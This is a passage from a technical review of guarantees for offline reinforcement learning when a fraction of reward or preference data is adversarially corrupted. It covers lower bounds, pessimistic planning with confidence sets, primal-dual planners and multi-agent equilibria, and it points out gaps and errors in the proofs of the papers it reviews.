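This rate omits the factor exp(2L), which multiplies the reward error. Since L can be as large as √H, the factor can reach about 560 for a run of ten steps. The factor arises because people almost always choose the better of two very unequal runs, so it is hard to infer from their labels how much better that run is. The proof also assumes that fitted reward differences never exceed L, although weights of length up to √d per step would allow larger ones. The last line of the proof contains a term of order ε/ξ²,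 where the theorem has ε/ξ. At ξ = 0.05, this term is 20 times as large. These problems do not change the rate in ε when the other quantities are fixed, but they can make the bound much weaker in a particular problem.

Uniform coverage matters because the planner works with θ̂, whose best policy may differ from the target policy. With uniform coverage, the planner is equally accurate for every reward. Without it, Mandal and colleagues use subgradient methods to search a set of plausible rewards.

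### A loss that grows with the number of features

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with corrupted scalar rewards, no method can guarantee a gap smaller than order Hdε. This holds for any amount of data, and even if the learner may decide in advance how often each state and action appears. Their proof uses a finite problem with d state–action pairs. At least one pair makes up no more than 1/d of the data. Call it the rare pair, and consider two worlds:

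| | Average reward of the rare pair | Average reward of one other pair | Reward of all remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor world | 0 | dε/2 | 0 |
| Rich world | dε | dε/2 | 0 |

Rewards are always 0 or 1. In the rich world, about N/d records show the rare pair, and about εN of these contain a reward of 1. The adversary can change all of those rewards to 0, which makes the data look the same as in the poor world. The learner then loses dε/2 per step in the poor world if it chooses the rare pair, and the same amount in the rich world if it chooses the other pair. The agent can repeat its choice for at least about half of the run, which gives the factor H.

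For d = 20 and ε = 0.01, the adversary can alter a fifth of the records of the rare pair, and the loss is 0.1 per step. At d = 100 it can alter all of them. The loss grows with d because the learner has d separate means to estimate, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. The error in estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution from corrupted data need not grow with the dimension in this way. Since ξ is at most 1/d, R-LSVI's error under the best possible coverage is of order H³dε, which matches the lower bound in d and ε but not in H.

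The proof does not apply directly to preference data, which has no recorded rewards to change. Neither Mandal and colleagues nor Nika and colleagues list a lower bound among their results. But if the adversary can rewrite trajectories, the doors example gives a lower bound of the same order. Suppose there are about d doors and the learner knows the true reward. Each door leads to the good room with probability 1/2, except the least-used door, where the probability is either 1/2 + q or 1/2 − q. Each record contains two runs, so the least-used door appears in at most 2/d of the records. The adversary can make this door look like the others by rewriting about 2q/d of all records, along with their labels, so its budget allows q = dε/2. The labels do not help the learner, because they depend only on the reward, which it already knows. In one of the two cases, the learner then has a loss of order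 q(H − 1), or Hdε.

An adversary who can change only labels can still cause a loss of order dε. Suppose people compare single actions from a set of d. Some action then appears in at most a fraction 2/d of the comparisons. In the earlier example of the noisy robot, an adversary could conceal a weight of up to about 4ε/p if a fraction p of the compared pairs was relevant to it. With p = 2/d, the adversary can conceal whether this action is better or worse than the rest if the difference is at most about 2dε. This argument does not extend to the factor H, because a label depends on the reward of the whole run. If a run repeats the rare state-action pair many times, even a small reward per step affects the labels. None of these papers settles whether the bound Hdε also holds when the adversary can change only labels.

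### Why the learner must know ε

The bonus in R-LSVI contains ε, so the learner must know the corruption fraction or an upper limit on it. When coverage is partial, no method can avoid this requirement, as Zhang and colleagues show with a choice between two actions. Suppose action 1 appears in a tenth of the records and earns 0.75 on average, while action 2 earns 0.5. The data may be clean, or action 1 may really earn 0.25 and the adversary may have altered 5% of all records in that action's favour. A method whose loss on clean data goes to zero must choose action 1, and it then loses 0.25 in the corrupted case. If action 1 appears in only an ε share of the records, this loss rises to 0.5, however small ε is. Poor coverage of the target policy does not cause the loss, because the best action in the corrupted case is action 2, which the data cover well.

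The argument carries over to preferences. Suppose one behaviour policy always takes action 2, and the other takes action 1 with probability 2ε and action 2 otherwise. Then only a fraction 2ε of the pairs compare different actions, and 75% of the labels in these pairs favour action 1. If the data are clean, action 1 is better by log 3, or about 1.10. If the adversary has reversed a net half of these labels, which uses its whole budget, action 2 is better by the same amount. A learner that does well on every clean dataset must choose action 1, so it loses 1.10 in the corrupted case, where α for the reward is only 1. A learner given ε can choose action 2 in both cases and lose 1.10 only if the data are clean. That loss violates no guarantee, because α is about 1/(2ε) when action 1 is the target, which makes the bound too large to rule it out.

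An online learner could avoid this problem by trying action 1 more often. Offline, uniform coverage removes the problem for R-LSVI, which then needs no bonus and can run without the value of ε if its regression method can. Mandal and colleagues' method still requires ε under uniform coverage, because trimmed maximum likelihood uses it to set how many records to discard. An upper bound on ε is enough, but that bound then replaces the true value in the guarantee.

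### General function classes

R-LSVI relies on robust linear regression. For nonlinear models such as neural networks, Ye and Yang keep the backward induction and pessimism but replace the regression with weighted least squares. They give less weight to records with few similar ones in the data, because a false record can distort the fit most where few others offset it.

For a record z_i, a state–action pair, they define the uncertainty

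U_i = sup |f(z_i) − f′(z_i)| / √(λ + Σ_j (f(z_j) − f′(z_j))²/σ_j²),

where f and f′ range over all candidate value functions and λ is a positive constant. U_i is large if two candidates can disagree about this record while they agree on most of the others. For linear functions, it is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the same measure of rarity as in the R-LSVI bonus, with Λ now a weighted sum over the records. The record's squared error then receives the weight 1/σ_i², where σ_i² = max(1, U_i/t) and t is a threshold. For example, take a finite one-step problem with λ = 1 and t = 0.1. If an action appears 100 times, each of its records keeps its full weight, and if it appears once, its only record gets about a tenth.

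The definition is circular, because each U_i depends on all the weights. Ye and Yang start with equal weights and recompute them until no σ_i² changes by more than a factor of 2. They prove that the procedure stops and that this accuracy is sufficient. In ordinary least squares, corruption of total size ζ widens the learner's margin of error by about √ζ. With the weights, the increase is about tζ, and choosing t in proportion to 1/ζ keeps it bounded. However, records with less weight also provide less evidence, which raises the bonus. In the linear case, with rewards scaled so that a run earns at most 1, the final bound is of order

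Hd^(3/2)/√N + dζ/N,

and Ye and Yang prove a lower bound of order dζ/N.

If the adversary alters a share ε of the records at every step, ζ can be as large as HεN, and the second term becomes Hdε. This is a better dependence on ε than the √ε of R-LSVI under partial coverage, but it requires stronger assumptions. The theorem requires a "well-explored" dataset in addition to coverage of the target policy, which is the only coverage condition mentioned in the abstract. Ye and Yang verify the "well-explored" condition for linear models whose feature covariance has a smallest eigenvalue of order 1/d, the highest possible order. That is uniform coverage, under which the error of R-LSVI is also proportional to ε.

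The method also requires knowing ζ. If ζ is unknown, Ye and Yang suggest setting t in proportion to 1/√N, which works as long as ζ grows no faster than √N. If the adversary controls a fixed share of the records, ζ can grow in proportion to N, and this choice is no longer safe. In their experiments, they tuned t and estimated uncertainty from disagreement among ten neural networks. They tested the method on three simulated walking and running tasks, each with four kinds of corrupted rewards or transitions. Its average score was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same algorithm without weights. It had the highest mean of the four methods tested in 11 of the 12 cases, though results varied widely between random seeds in several cases.

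Ye and Yang assume a different attacker from that of Zhang and colleagues. Their adversary intervenes while someone is collecting the data, by changing a reward or a next state before the collector sees it. The run then continues from the false state, so counting the records that differ from a clean dataset would be misleading, because one intervention can change everything after it. They measure corruption by Bellman residuals instead. The Bellman operator T turns a function g of the next state into the expected reward plus future value,

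(Tg)(s, a) = E[r + g(s′) | s, a].

Let T_D be the corresponding operator for the corrupted data. The corruption of a record is the absolute difference between Tg and T_D g at its state and action, and ζ is the sum of these differences over all records and steps.

According to Nika and colleagues, this measure is not well defined for preference data, since T_D averages observed rewards. A reversed label also concerns two whole runs and changes no reward or transition at any particular step, so no record has a residual that could reflect it. The problem with defining the measure is one of their reasons for staying with linear models. The other is that they know of no robust maximum-likelihood method for rewards beyond generalised linear models.

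Mandal and colleagues are more optimistic and write that their algorithm for uniform coverage can be generalised with the method of Ye and Yang. The two positions are compatible if the method is used only for planning. Once the learner has fitted and fixed a reward, every recorded step has a numerical reward, and false transitions have a well-defined residual. But the corrupted labels have already affected the fitted reward by then, and limiting that damage for a nonlinear reward would still require the robust estimator that Nika and colleagues say is missing.

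## Guarantees when only the target policy is covered

Under uniform coverage a single fitted reward, with weights θ̂, is enough. When the data cover only the target policy, θ̂ can be far from the true weights θ\* in other directions, so Mandal and colleagues keep a confidence set Θ. It contains all reward weights of length at most √(Hd) whose average log-likelihood on the corrupted data falls short of that of θ̂ by at most

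ζ = 6εH√d + 2(d/N) log(HN/δ).

With high probability, θ\* belongs to Θ. Planning pessimistically over Θ requires many calls to a robust planner. If the planner returns only a policy and its value, the guarantee is of order ε^(1/4). If it also returns the policy's average features, the guarantee is of order √ε, but under a different coverage condition.

### The pessimistic problem

The learner tries to solve

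max over π of min over θ ∈ Θ of [V(π; θ) − R(θ)],

where R(θ) is the expected reward of a fixed reference policy under the weights θ. The reference is necessary because labels fix only reward differences, so only the limit on the length of θ rules out a reduction of every trajectory's reward by the same amount. The learner computes the minimum separately for each policy, and without R(θ) it could charge one policy with a larger reduction than another.

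For example, suppose the labels show only that action B is worth between 1 less and 3 more than action A, and the vector of the two rewards has Euclidean norm at most 10. Then A could be worth as little as −8.4 (when B is worth −5.4), and B could be worth as little as −7.6 (when A is worth −6.6). A learner that compares these two worst cases chooses B and may earn 1 less than A would give. If the learner instead measures both actions relative to A, then A's value is exactly 0 and B's is −1 at worst, so it chooses A.

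The choice of reference matters, because the learner would have chosen B if B had been the reference. Mandal and colleagues do not specify a reference, but their proof needs the data to cover pairs in which one run comes from the target policy and the other from the reference. A bounded relative condition number α ensures this coverage if the reference is the second behaviour policy. The learner must then estimate that policy's average features from the recorded runs, some of which may be forged. The forgeries do little harm, since they can move the average by at most 2ε√H and R(θ) by at most 2εH√d.

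Let θ† be the member of Θ that is least favourable to the target policy π\*, and suppose that the learned policy π̂ falls short of the pessimistic optimum by e. Since θ\* belongs to Θ, the true lead of π̂ over the reference is at least its worst-case lead. That lead is at most e below the worst-case lead of π\*. Therefore

V(π\*; θ\*) − V(π̂; θ\*) ≤ E[x·(θ\* − θ†)] + e,

where x is the feature difference between a run of the target policy and a run of the reference. The expectation on the right does not involve π̂, so the data need not cover the learned policy.

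The average of x·(θ\* − θ†) is at most the square root of the average of its square, and that average is at most α times the same average over the recorded pairs. Both θ\* and θ† explain the labels about as well as θ̂ does. Mandal and colleagues deduce that the label probabilities they predict differ, in average square, by at most the order of ζ. Translating probabilities back into rewards costs a factor κ, and the first term on the right is then at most of order

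κ√α · (√(εH)·d^(1/4) + √((d/N) log(HdN/δ))).

The factor κ is the largest slope of σ⁻¹ over the probabilities that can occur. In the logistic model, the slope is 2 + e^z + e^(−z) when one run's reward exceeds the other's by z. This is 4 when the rewards are equal, about 22 when they differ by 3, and about 22,000 when they differ by 10. Mandal and colleagues treat κ as a constant, although it can be very large when runs are long.

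This part of the error grows like √ε even before any planning. The set Θ contains every reward whose log-likelihood is within order ε of the maximum. Near the maximum, the log-likelihood falls with the square of the distance, so these rewards can be off by order √ε. When α is bounded, no method can improve on this rate in general, as the earlier example of a thinly covered feature showed.

### Descent over rewards

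Searching over policies for the one with the best worst case is awkward, because each policy has its own least favourable reward. Mandal and colleagues exchange the maximum and the minimum and search over rewards instead:

min over θ ∈ Θ of [V\*(θ) − R(θ)], with V\*(θ) = max over π of V(π; θ).

For a fixed θ, finding V\*(θ) is an ordinary planning problem with known rewards, which a robust planner can handle.

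The exchange relies on linearity. A policy's value is V(π; θ) = m_π·θ, where the vector m_π contains the policy's average features at each of the H steps. This value is linear in θ and also in the policy's occupancy measure, the probability of each state and action at each step. The occupancy measures form a convex set, and Θ is convex because the logistic log-likelihood is concave in θ. The two orders are therefore equivalent by a standard minimax theorem.

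Linearity also makes V\* convex, since the maximum of linear functions is convex. With two policies whose average features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), V\*(θ) is the larger of the two weights. It equals 1 at θ = (1, 0) and at θ = (0, 1), but only 1/2 halfway between them. A convex function has no local minima apart from its global one, so the learner can simply move downhill:

1. Start from some θ_1 in Θ.
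2. In round t, run the planner with reward weights θ_t and obtain an estimate g_t of the slope of V\* there.
3. Subtract the reference policy's average features m_ref from g_t, take a small step against the result, and move to the nearest point of Θ if the step has left it.
4. After T rounds, average the weights θ_1, …, θ_T, run the planner once more on the average θ̄, and return the policy.

At a kink, where two policies tie, V\* has no unique slope. The method then works with any subgradient, meaning any vector g that satisfies

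V\*(θ′) ≥ V\*(θ) + g·(θ′ − θ) for every θ′.

Step 4 can fail because a policy that is best for θ̄ need not have a good worst case. Suppose the task has one step and two actions, the true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and both the target policy and the reference always choose A. Comparisons involving B are so rare that Θ barely constrains the two rewards. Suppose also that the descent starts from a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B, with a step length of 0.1. Each round raises A and lowers B by 0.1, so after five rounds both are at 1/2. If the planner breaks ties in favour of A, its policy then matches the reference, the slope is zero, and the weights stop changing. The average over all rounds still favours B, however many rounds follow. The last call to the planner therefore returns B, which earns 1 less than the target policy.

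This example has no corruption and an exact planner. The target never differs from the reference, so α is zero and the theorems guarantee a loss close to zero. The proof fails where it bounds the difference between the minima of two functions by the smallest gap between the functions, because only the largest gap is a valid bound.

A standard change repairs the argument if the learner knows the average features of the policies it has computed. Instead of planning for θ̄, it picks one of the policies π_1, …, π_T at random and follows it for a whole run. In the example, five of the policies choose B and the rest choose A, so after 1,000 rounds the expected loss is 0.005. In general, if D bounds the distance between members of Θ and G the length of the slopes, then for every θ in Θ the descent guarantees

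average of (m_{π_t} − m_ref)·θ ≥ average of (m_{π_t} − m_ref)·θ_t − DG/√T.

Suppose each π_t does at least as well as the target policy under θ_t, up to an error f. Then the right-hand side is at least the target policy's worst-case lead minus (f + DG/√T), as the gap bound requires.

The random choice removes a second difficulty. Mandal and colleagues require the planner to be accurate about V\*(θ_t) at every reward the descent visits, but their coverage conditions concern only the target policy, and the best policy for θ_t may be a different one that the data barely cover. With the random choice, π_t only has to match the target. However, only the second of the two methods below estimates average features, so the printed proof for the first remains incomplete.

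### A planner that returns only values

R-LSVI returns a policy and an estimate V̂(θ) of its value, which is off by at most f. A learner can estimate a slope by changing θ slightly and calling the planner again, but a small change magnifies the planner's error. Suppose the true slope in some direction is 0.5 and f = 0.05. Over a distance of 0.1, the true value rises by 0.05, but the estimated change can be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15, so the inferred slope lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Over a distance of 1, the inferred slope lies between 0.4 and 0.6, as long as V\* has no kink in between.

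Mandal and colleagues use random directions. They draw a vector u of independent standard normal numbers, replace V\* by the smoothed function

V_μ(θ) = E[V\*(θ + μu)],

and use the fact that its gradient depends only on values:

∇V_μ(θ) = E[ (V\*(θ + μu) − V\*(θ))/μ · u ].

Here μ is the step size and is unrelated to the transition measures μ_h. In each round, the learner draws K directions, replaces V\* with V̂, and averages the K results. The reference policy needs no such estimate because R is linear with slope m_ref.

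Two errors remain when K is large. Each difference of two values can be off by 2f, and dividing by μ turns this into an error of order f/μ. Smoothing raises the function near its kinks by an amount proportional to μ. With suitable constants a and b, the total is

a·f/μ + b·μ,

which is smallest at μ = √(af/b), where it equals 2√(abf). For a = b = 1 and f = 0.01, the best step is 0.1 and the error is 0.2. Steps of 0.01 and 1 both give an error of about 1.01. No choice of μ brings this bound below the order of √f.

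Combined with the bound from the pessimistic problem, this gives the theorem of Mandal and colleagues for an arbitrary planner:

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ f + 8√f·(Hd)^(1/4) + cκ√α·(√(εH)·d^(1/4) + √((d/N) log(HdN/δ))),

where c is a constant. For R-LSVI under a bounded α, f is of order H²d√(αε) once N is large. Its square root is of order ε^(1/4), and the final bound, up to logarithms, is

H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4).

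The ε^(1/4) term determines how the bound behaves as ε goes to zero, but it exceeds the first term only if αε is below 1/(κ⁴H³d). With ten steps, twenty features and α = κ = 1, this means fewer than one corrupted record in 20,000.

The constants in the printed proof are too small. The chosen μ is meant to cancel the length of the random directions, which grows with the number of weights, but it enlarges the f/μ error instead. Balancing the proof's two error terms correctly would multiply the ε^(1/4) term by about √(Hd) and leave the exponent of ε unchanged.

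The theorem requires N to be at least of order H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³, and Mandal and colleagues give the same figure for the number of calls to the planner. They multiply the number of rounds, of order √(Hd)·H√d/ε, by the number of directions per round, of order H²d·d³/ε². That product is H^(7/2)d⁵/ε³, which is larger by a factor of H², or 100 for ten steps. However, these formulas use ε where the underlying convergence theorem has the planner's error f. Since f is of order √ε, the number of calls would need to grow only like ε^(−3/2). The proof also requires at least one record per call, but the algorithm runs every call on the same half of the data, so the figure is better understood as the amount of computation the method needs than as the amount of data.

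### A planner that also returns average features

A policy's average features already are a subgradient. If π is the best policy for θ, then for every θ′

V\*(θ′) ≥ m_π·θ′ = V\*(θ) + m_π·(θ′ − θ).

The inequality holds because the best policy for θ′ does at least as well as π. If π is within f of the best, the inequality still holds with f subtracted from the right-hand side. The error f is no longer divided by a small step, and descent solves the pessimistic problem to within f plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T.

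The quantity m_π depends on the true transitions, which the learner does not know, and R-LSVI does not output it. Mandal and colleagues therefore build a new planner by adapting the primal-dual method of Gabbianelli and colleagues from discounted problems with clean data to finite-horizon problems with corrupted data.

The method starts from planning as a linear programme. Let q_h(s, a) be the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h, let m_h be the average features at that step, and let p₁ be the distribution of the first state. The programme is to maximise Σ_h m_h·θ_h subject to

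- Σ_a q_1(s, a) = p₁(s),
- Σ_a q_{h+1}(s′, a) = μ_h(s′)·m_h,
- m_h = Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a)φ(s, a), with q_h ≥ 0.

The first two constraints specify where the agent can be. In the second, the probability of the next state depends on the current step only through m_h, because transitions are linear in the features. There may be infinitely many values q_h(s, a), but each m_h has only d entries.

A Lagrangian replaces constraints by penalties. With a multiplier V_h(s) for each constraint on states and a vector w_h for the definition of m_h, it is

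L = Σ_s p₁(s)V_1(s) + Σ_h m_h·(θ_h − w_h) + Σ_{h<H} Σ_{s′} V_{h+1}(s′) μ_h(s′)·m_h + Σ_h Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a)[w_h·φ(s, a) − V_h(s)].

The programme's solution is a saddle point of L, where q and m maximise L while V and w minimise it. At that point, the multiplier V_h(s) is the value of state s, and the multiplier w_h gives the value of action a in that state as w_h·φ(s, a). The vector w_h equals θ_h plus the feature weights that represent the expected value of the next state.

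The learner computes V and q instead of storing them. It computes the policy from w_h, giving action a in state s a probability proportional to exp(c·w_h·φ(s, a)) for some constant c, and takes V_h(s) to be the average of w_h·φ(s, a) under that policy. The occupancy q_h follows from the policy and m_{h−1}. This leaves 2Hd numbers to store, regardless of the number of states.

To improve m_h, the learner needs the derivative of L,

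θ_h + Σ_{s′} V_{h+1}(s′)μ_h(s′) − w_h,

which contains the unknown μ_h. Multiplying it by the data covariance Σ_h = E[φφᵀ] turns it into an average over recorded transitions, but the learner would then have to multiply by the inverse of Σ_h, which it does not know either. Gabbianelli and colleagues avoid this by writing m_h = Σ_h y_h and searching over y_h instead. The derivative with respect to y_h is

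E[ φ(s, a)·(r + V_{h+1}(s′) − w_h·φ(s, a)) ],

where (s, a, s′) is a recorded transition at step h and r = φ(s, a)·θ_h. It is an average over data and requires no inverse. The bracket is the amount by which the reward plus the value of the next state exceeds the value that w_h predicts.

The derivative with respect to w_h is also an average over data. It is the difference between two estimates of the average features at step h. The first weights each recorded transition from step h−1 by φ·y_{h−1} and uses the features of the action the policy would choose in the next state. The second weights each record from step h by φ·y_h. The generalized coverage ratio ν bounds the length of the vector y that represents the target policy, and therefore the size of these weights.

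The planner then alternates small descent steps in w with small ascent steps in y. It randomly splits the data into two batches for each time step of the task in each iteration, so that each derivative is estimated from fresh records. About an ε share of the records in each batch may be forged, so Mandal and colleagues replace the ordinary average with a robust mean. This needs a batch of about (d/ε) log d records and has an error of order σ√ε, where σ² bounds the variance in any direction. If only this variance bound is known, no estimator can improve the dependence on ε, because an ε share of genuine records may lie σ/√ε from the others and move the mean by σ√ε, and the learner cannot tell them from forgeries.

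At the end, the planner averages the w_h and the y_h over all iterations. The averaged w_h give the policy. To obtain its features, the planner multiplies the averaged y_h by a robust estimate of Σ_h, which gives a vector v̂_h for each step. If N is at least of order H²d⁴ν⁴/ε², up to logarithms of d and of the number of actions, the policy's shortfall is of order

f = ν√ε·H²d^(3/2),

and the vectors satisfy

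V\*(θ′) ≥ V\*(θ) + Σ_h v̂_h·(θ′_h − θ_h) − O(f) for every θ′.

The printed theorem has θ_h where this inequality has θ′_h − θ_h. This must be a typo, because setting θ′ = θ would then imply that V\*(θ) is at most of order f. The appendix states the general definition correctly. The descent algorithm also has a sign error: it adds m_ref to the slope, but the slope of V\* − R requires subtracting it.

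The proof also treats the returned policy as a random choice among the iterates, but the algorithm averages their weights. It assumes that Σ_h y_h equals the average features exactly, while the alternating steps enforce this equality only approximately. A complete proof would have to bound this error, because the repaired final step above also needs accurate features.

The planner's sampling error falls only like N^(−1/4) because the proof uses √N iterations with separate batches, so N must grow like 1/ε² for the error to reach order √ε. The outer descent needs about 1/(εν) calls to the planner according to the paper, and about 1/ε according to the conference slides of Mandal and colleagues. The paper's count falls as ν grows because the descent then tolerates a larger error.

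With this planner, Mandal and colleagues state a final gap of order

νκ√ε·H²d^(3/2)

in their overview, while the corresponding proposition omits κ. Both omit the √α that multiplies the error in the reward. The two methods compare as follows, with only the dependence on ε shown.

| | Values only | Values and average features |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | R-LSVI | Primal-dual method |
| Coverage for rewards | α | α |
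| Coverage for transitions | α | ν |
| Error in the pessimistic problem | √f | f |
| Suboptimality gap | ε^(1/4) | ε^(1/2) |
| Calls to the planner | 1/ε³ | 1/ε |
| Records required | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |

### How much the second bound improves on the first

The second guarantee has a better exponent, but it requires a bounded ν as well as a bounded α. It therefore does not show that preference data allow an error of order √ε under a bounded α alone. R-LSVI achieves this with scalar rewards. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave the question open.

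The second bound is also larger for many values of ε. With ten steps, twenty features, α = ν = κ = 1, and the hidden constants set to 1, the first bound is 2,000√ε + 168ε^(1/4) and the second is about 8,900√ε. In this example, the second is smaller only if fewer than about one record in three million is corrupted.

This comparison reflects the analysis more than the method. The proof bounds the largest eigenvalue of Σ_h by d, but that eigenvalue cannot exceed 1 if features have length at most 1. The proof also bounds the length of the vector y by ν, where the assumption gives √ν.

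The robust means may be unnecessary when ε is small. If y has length at most √ν and any features longer than 1 are shortened to length 1, each record contributes a vector of length at most 2√ν to the derivative for w_h. Altering an ε share of the records can then move an ordinary average by at most 4ε√ν, which is proportional to ε instead of √ε. A similar limit holds for the derivative for y_h. The planning error could therefore be much smaller than the theorem's bound, but the total error would still be of order √ε because of the uncertainty about the reward.

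The first method's planning error and reward error are both of order √ε. The further square root, which gives ε^(1/4), arises only when the learner reconstructs slopes from values. A learner with unlimited computing time could instead evaluate V̂(θ) − R(θ) on a fine grid over Θ and find the minimum to within about 2f. This is impractical because the number of grid points would be exponential in Hd, but it suggests that the ε^(1/4) rate comes from the difficulty of the search rather than the damage done by the adversary.

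### Rewards that are not linear in their parameters

Both methods depend on rewards that are linear in θ. If the reward is a neural network with weights θ, the likelihood is no longer concave, so Θ need not be convex, and V\* need not be convex either. Suppose that one action earns 1 − θ² and another earns 0, with θ between −2 and 2, so that V\*(θ) = max(1 − θ², 0). A descent that starts at θ = 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero, even though V\* is at its maximum of 1. Averaging also fails, since V\* is 0 at θ = −1.5 and 1.5 but 1 at their average.

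Exchanging the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards can also change the answer. Suppose the data leave exactly two possible rewards for two actions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no mixture of them. A policy chosen before the reward is known can guarantee an expected reward of 1/2 by picking each action half of the time. But the best action earns 1 under either reward, so minimising V\* over rewards gives 1. Planning for either reward returns a single action, which earns 0 under the other reward.

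Linearity in θ still allows complicated features. For example, the assumption covers a network whose lower layers are fixed and whose last layer alone is trained on preferences. Mandal and colleagues show that the exchange also holds for rewards that are linear in features of the whole trajectory and do not split into a sum over steps. The best policy may then depend on the full history. Finding it is hard even with clean data and a known reward, so the reduction to a robust planner no longer gives an efficient method.

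## Corrupted preferences of several agents

When several agents share an environment, such as robots from different companies in one building, each has its own reward, and no single policy is best for all of them. Nika and colleagues extend the corruption guarantees to this case. Each record contains two joint trajectories, which show the actions of all n agents, and n labels, one for each agent's preference between the two trajectories. The adversary is the same as before, but each record it alters can now contain n false labels, so it can corrupt an ε share of every agent's labels at once.

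### Games and equilibria

In a Markov game, all agents act at the same time, and their joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. Transitions and rewards are again linear in the features φ(s, a), where a is now the joint action. Each agent i has its own reward weights θ_i.

For example, suppose robots A and B meet in a narrow corridor, where each can go or wait. If exactly one goes, it earns 2 and the other earns 1. If both go or both wait, they earn nothing. "A goes and B waits" is a Nash equilibrium because the robots choose independently and neither can gain by changing only its own policy. "B goes and A waits" is another.

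The Nash gap measures how far a joint policy π is from an equilibrium. It adds up what each agent could gain by deviating alone:

Gap(π) = Σ_i [max over π_i′ of V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π)],

where π_−i stands for the policies of the other agents. If both robots go, each could earn 1 by waiting, so the gap is 2. If both wait, each could earn 2 by going, and the gap is 4. With a single agent, the Nash gap is the suboptimality gap with the best policy as the target.

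A coarse correlated equilibrium also allows the agents to follow a shared random signal. Suppose a traffic light lets A go half of the time and B the other half. Each robot then earns 1.5 on average. A robot that ignored the light would earn only 1 by always going, or 0.5 by always waiting. A joint policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition.

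### Minimising an estimated gap

The learner cannot compute the true gap, so it minimises an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. Under uniform coverage, the method has three stages:

1. Fit each agent's reward weights to half of the records by trimmed maximum likelihood, and form a ball around the fitted weights that should contain the true ones. For each state and joint action, compute the highest and lowest reward that weights in the ball allow.
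2. For every joint policy π and every agent i, work backwards through the other half with robust regression, as in R-LSVI. The lowest rewards give a pessimistic estimate of V_i(π), and the highest give an optimistic estimate of the best value agent i could get against π_−i.
3. Subtract the pessimistic estimate from the optimistic one, add up the differences over the agents, and return the policy with the smallest total.

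The estimated gap is at least as large as the true gap, up to regression error. A true equilibrium has a true gap of zero and the estimates are accurate, so its estimated gap is small. The returned policy's estimated gap is no larger, so its true gap is also small.

If Σ_diff and the matrices Σ_h both have uniform coverage at level ξ ≥ 5ε, and N is at least of order H^(3/2)(d + log(n/δ))/ε², the theorem bounds the Nash gap by a multiple of

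(Hn/ξ)·[exp(H + √log(n/(2δε))) + H√d]·ε + H²n·poly(d)/(ξ√N).

With everything else fixed, the first term is of order nε^(1−o(1)). The factor n appears because the gap is a sum over agents. The factor exp(H), which the paper's table of results leaves out, is about 22,000 for ten steps.

The number of agents can also affect the bound through d and ξ. If every joint action has its own feature coordinate, ten agents with two actions each need 1,024 coordinates, even in a game with one state, and ξ is then at most 1/1,024. Features that add up each agent's separate contribution avoid this growth, but they cannot represent two robots blocking each other.

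The search over all policies also creates a statistical problem. The regression guarantee holds for one policy fixed in advance, but the proof applies it to every policy at once. Suppose no second-step state occurs twice in the data, and one action is always good and another always bad. A policy that takes the good action at the recorded states and the bad one elsewhere looks perfect on the data but does badly on new runs. The theorem therefore needs either few states or a restricted class of policies.

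### Covering one equilibrium and its deviations

Unilateral coverage is a much weaker condition. It requires the data to cover some Nash equilibrium π\* and every joint policy that results when a single agent deviates from π\*. In the corridor, if the equilibrium is "A goes and B waits", the data must also show both robots waiting and both going, but need not show A waiting while B goes. With ten agents and two actions each, the data must cover only 11 of the 1,024 joint actions if the equilibrium involves no randomisation. If all agents randomise over all their actions in equilibrium, however, the data must cover all 1,024.

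Covering only the equilibrium would not be enough. If the data never show both robots going, the learner cannot tell whether the waiting robot would gain by going too. Nika and colleagues cite earlier results showing that unilateral coverage is necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees in Markov games.

Let α be the largest relative condition number over π\* and all these deviations, for rewards and transitions alike. After enough steps of the search described below, the stated bound on the Nash gap is of order

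n√α·(H^(5/2)d^(3/4)√ε + H²·poly(d)/√N).

The proof also contains the factor κ from the single-agent analysis, which the statement leaves out.

### A substitute for the gradient

Under this weaker condition, the learner keeps a confidence set Θ for each agent, as in the single-agent case, and looks for the rewards in Θ that maximize the gap. Mandal and colleagues used a primal-dual planner to reach order √ε in their search over rewards, but Nika and colleagues know of no such theory for Markov games. They instead use gradient ascent with a substitute for the gradient.

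The first substitution replaces the candidate policy with the equilibrium π\*. If a policy π̃ has the smallest estimated gap under some rewards in Θ, its true gap under those rewards is of order n√ε, and so is the gap of π\*. The learner can therefore try to increase the gap of π\* instead.

Values are linear in the weights, so the gradient of this gap with respect to θ_i is the average features under agent i's best deviation minus those under π\*. The learner has access to neither policy, so it instead uses the difference between the average features of the two behaviour policies, which it estimates from the records with a robust mean.

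The ascent uses the two vectors only through their products with differences θ_i − θ_i′ between members of Θ, so the vectors themselves may be quite different. As in the single-agent proof, all members of Θ nearly agree on the average reward differences between covered policies. Both products are therefore of order √(αε), up to κ and factors of H and d, and exchanging the vectors causes an error of the same order. This error is not divided by a small step, whereas such a division led to ε^(1/4) in Mandal and colleagues' first method.

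The same argument implies that the ascent achieves very little. The gap of π\* lies between zero and order n√ε for all rewards in Θ, so no search can raise it by more than that. The substitute gradient does not depend on θ_i, so each step moves in the same direction until the search reaches the edge of Θ. The proof would work equally well from any starting point in Θ, and the √ε rate comes from the coverage condition.

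### From the fitted rewards to the true ones

The proof has a more serious problem. It begins by claiming that the gap of π̃ under the true rewards exceeds that of π\* by at most order n√ε. This is already the theorem, because π\* has no gap under the true rewards. The lemma cited for the claim applies only to the rewards the learner used to compute π̃.

The claim can fail even with unlimited clean data. Suppose the robots meet twice, and a swap means that A waits and B goes. In the recorded runs, the robots swap in both rounds or in neither, and all combinations of the other joint actions occur. The labels therefore determine the total reward from two swaps, but not how it divides between the rounds. Suppose a swap's true reward to each robot is −1 in the first round and +1 in the second, while the other outcomes give the same rewards as before. The set Θ also contains the reverse, +1 and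 then −1.

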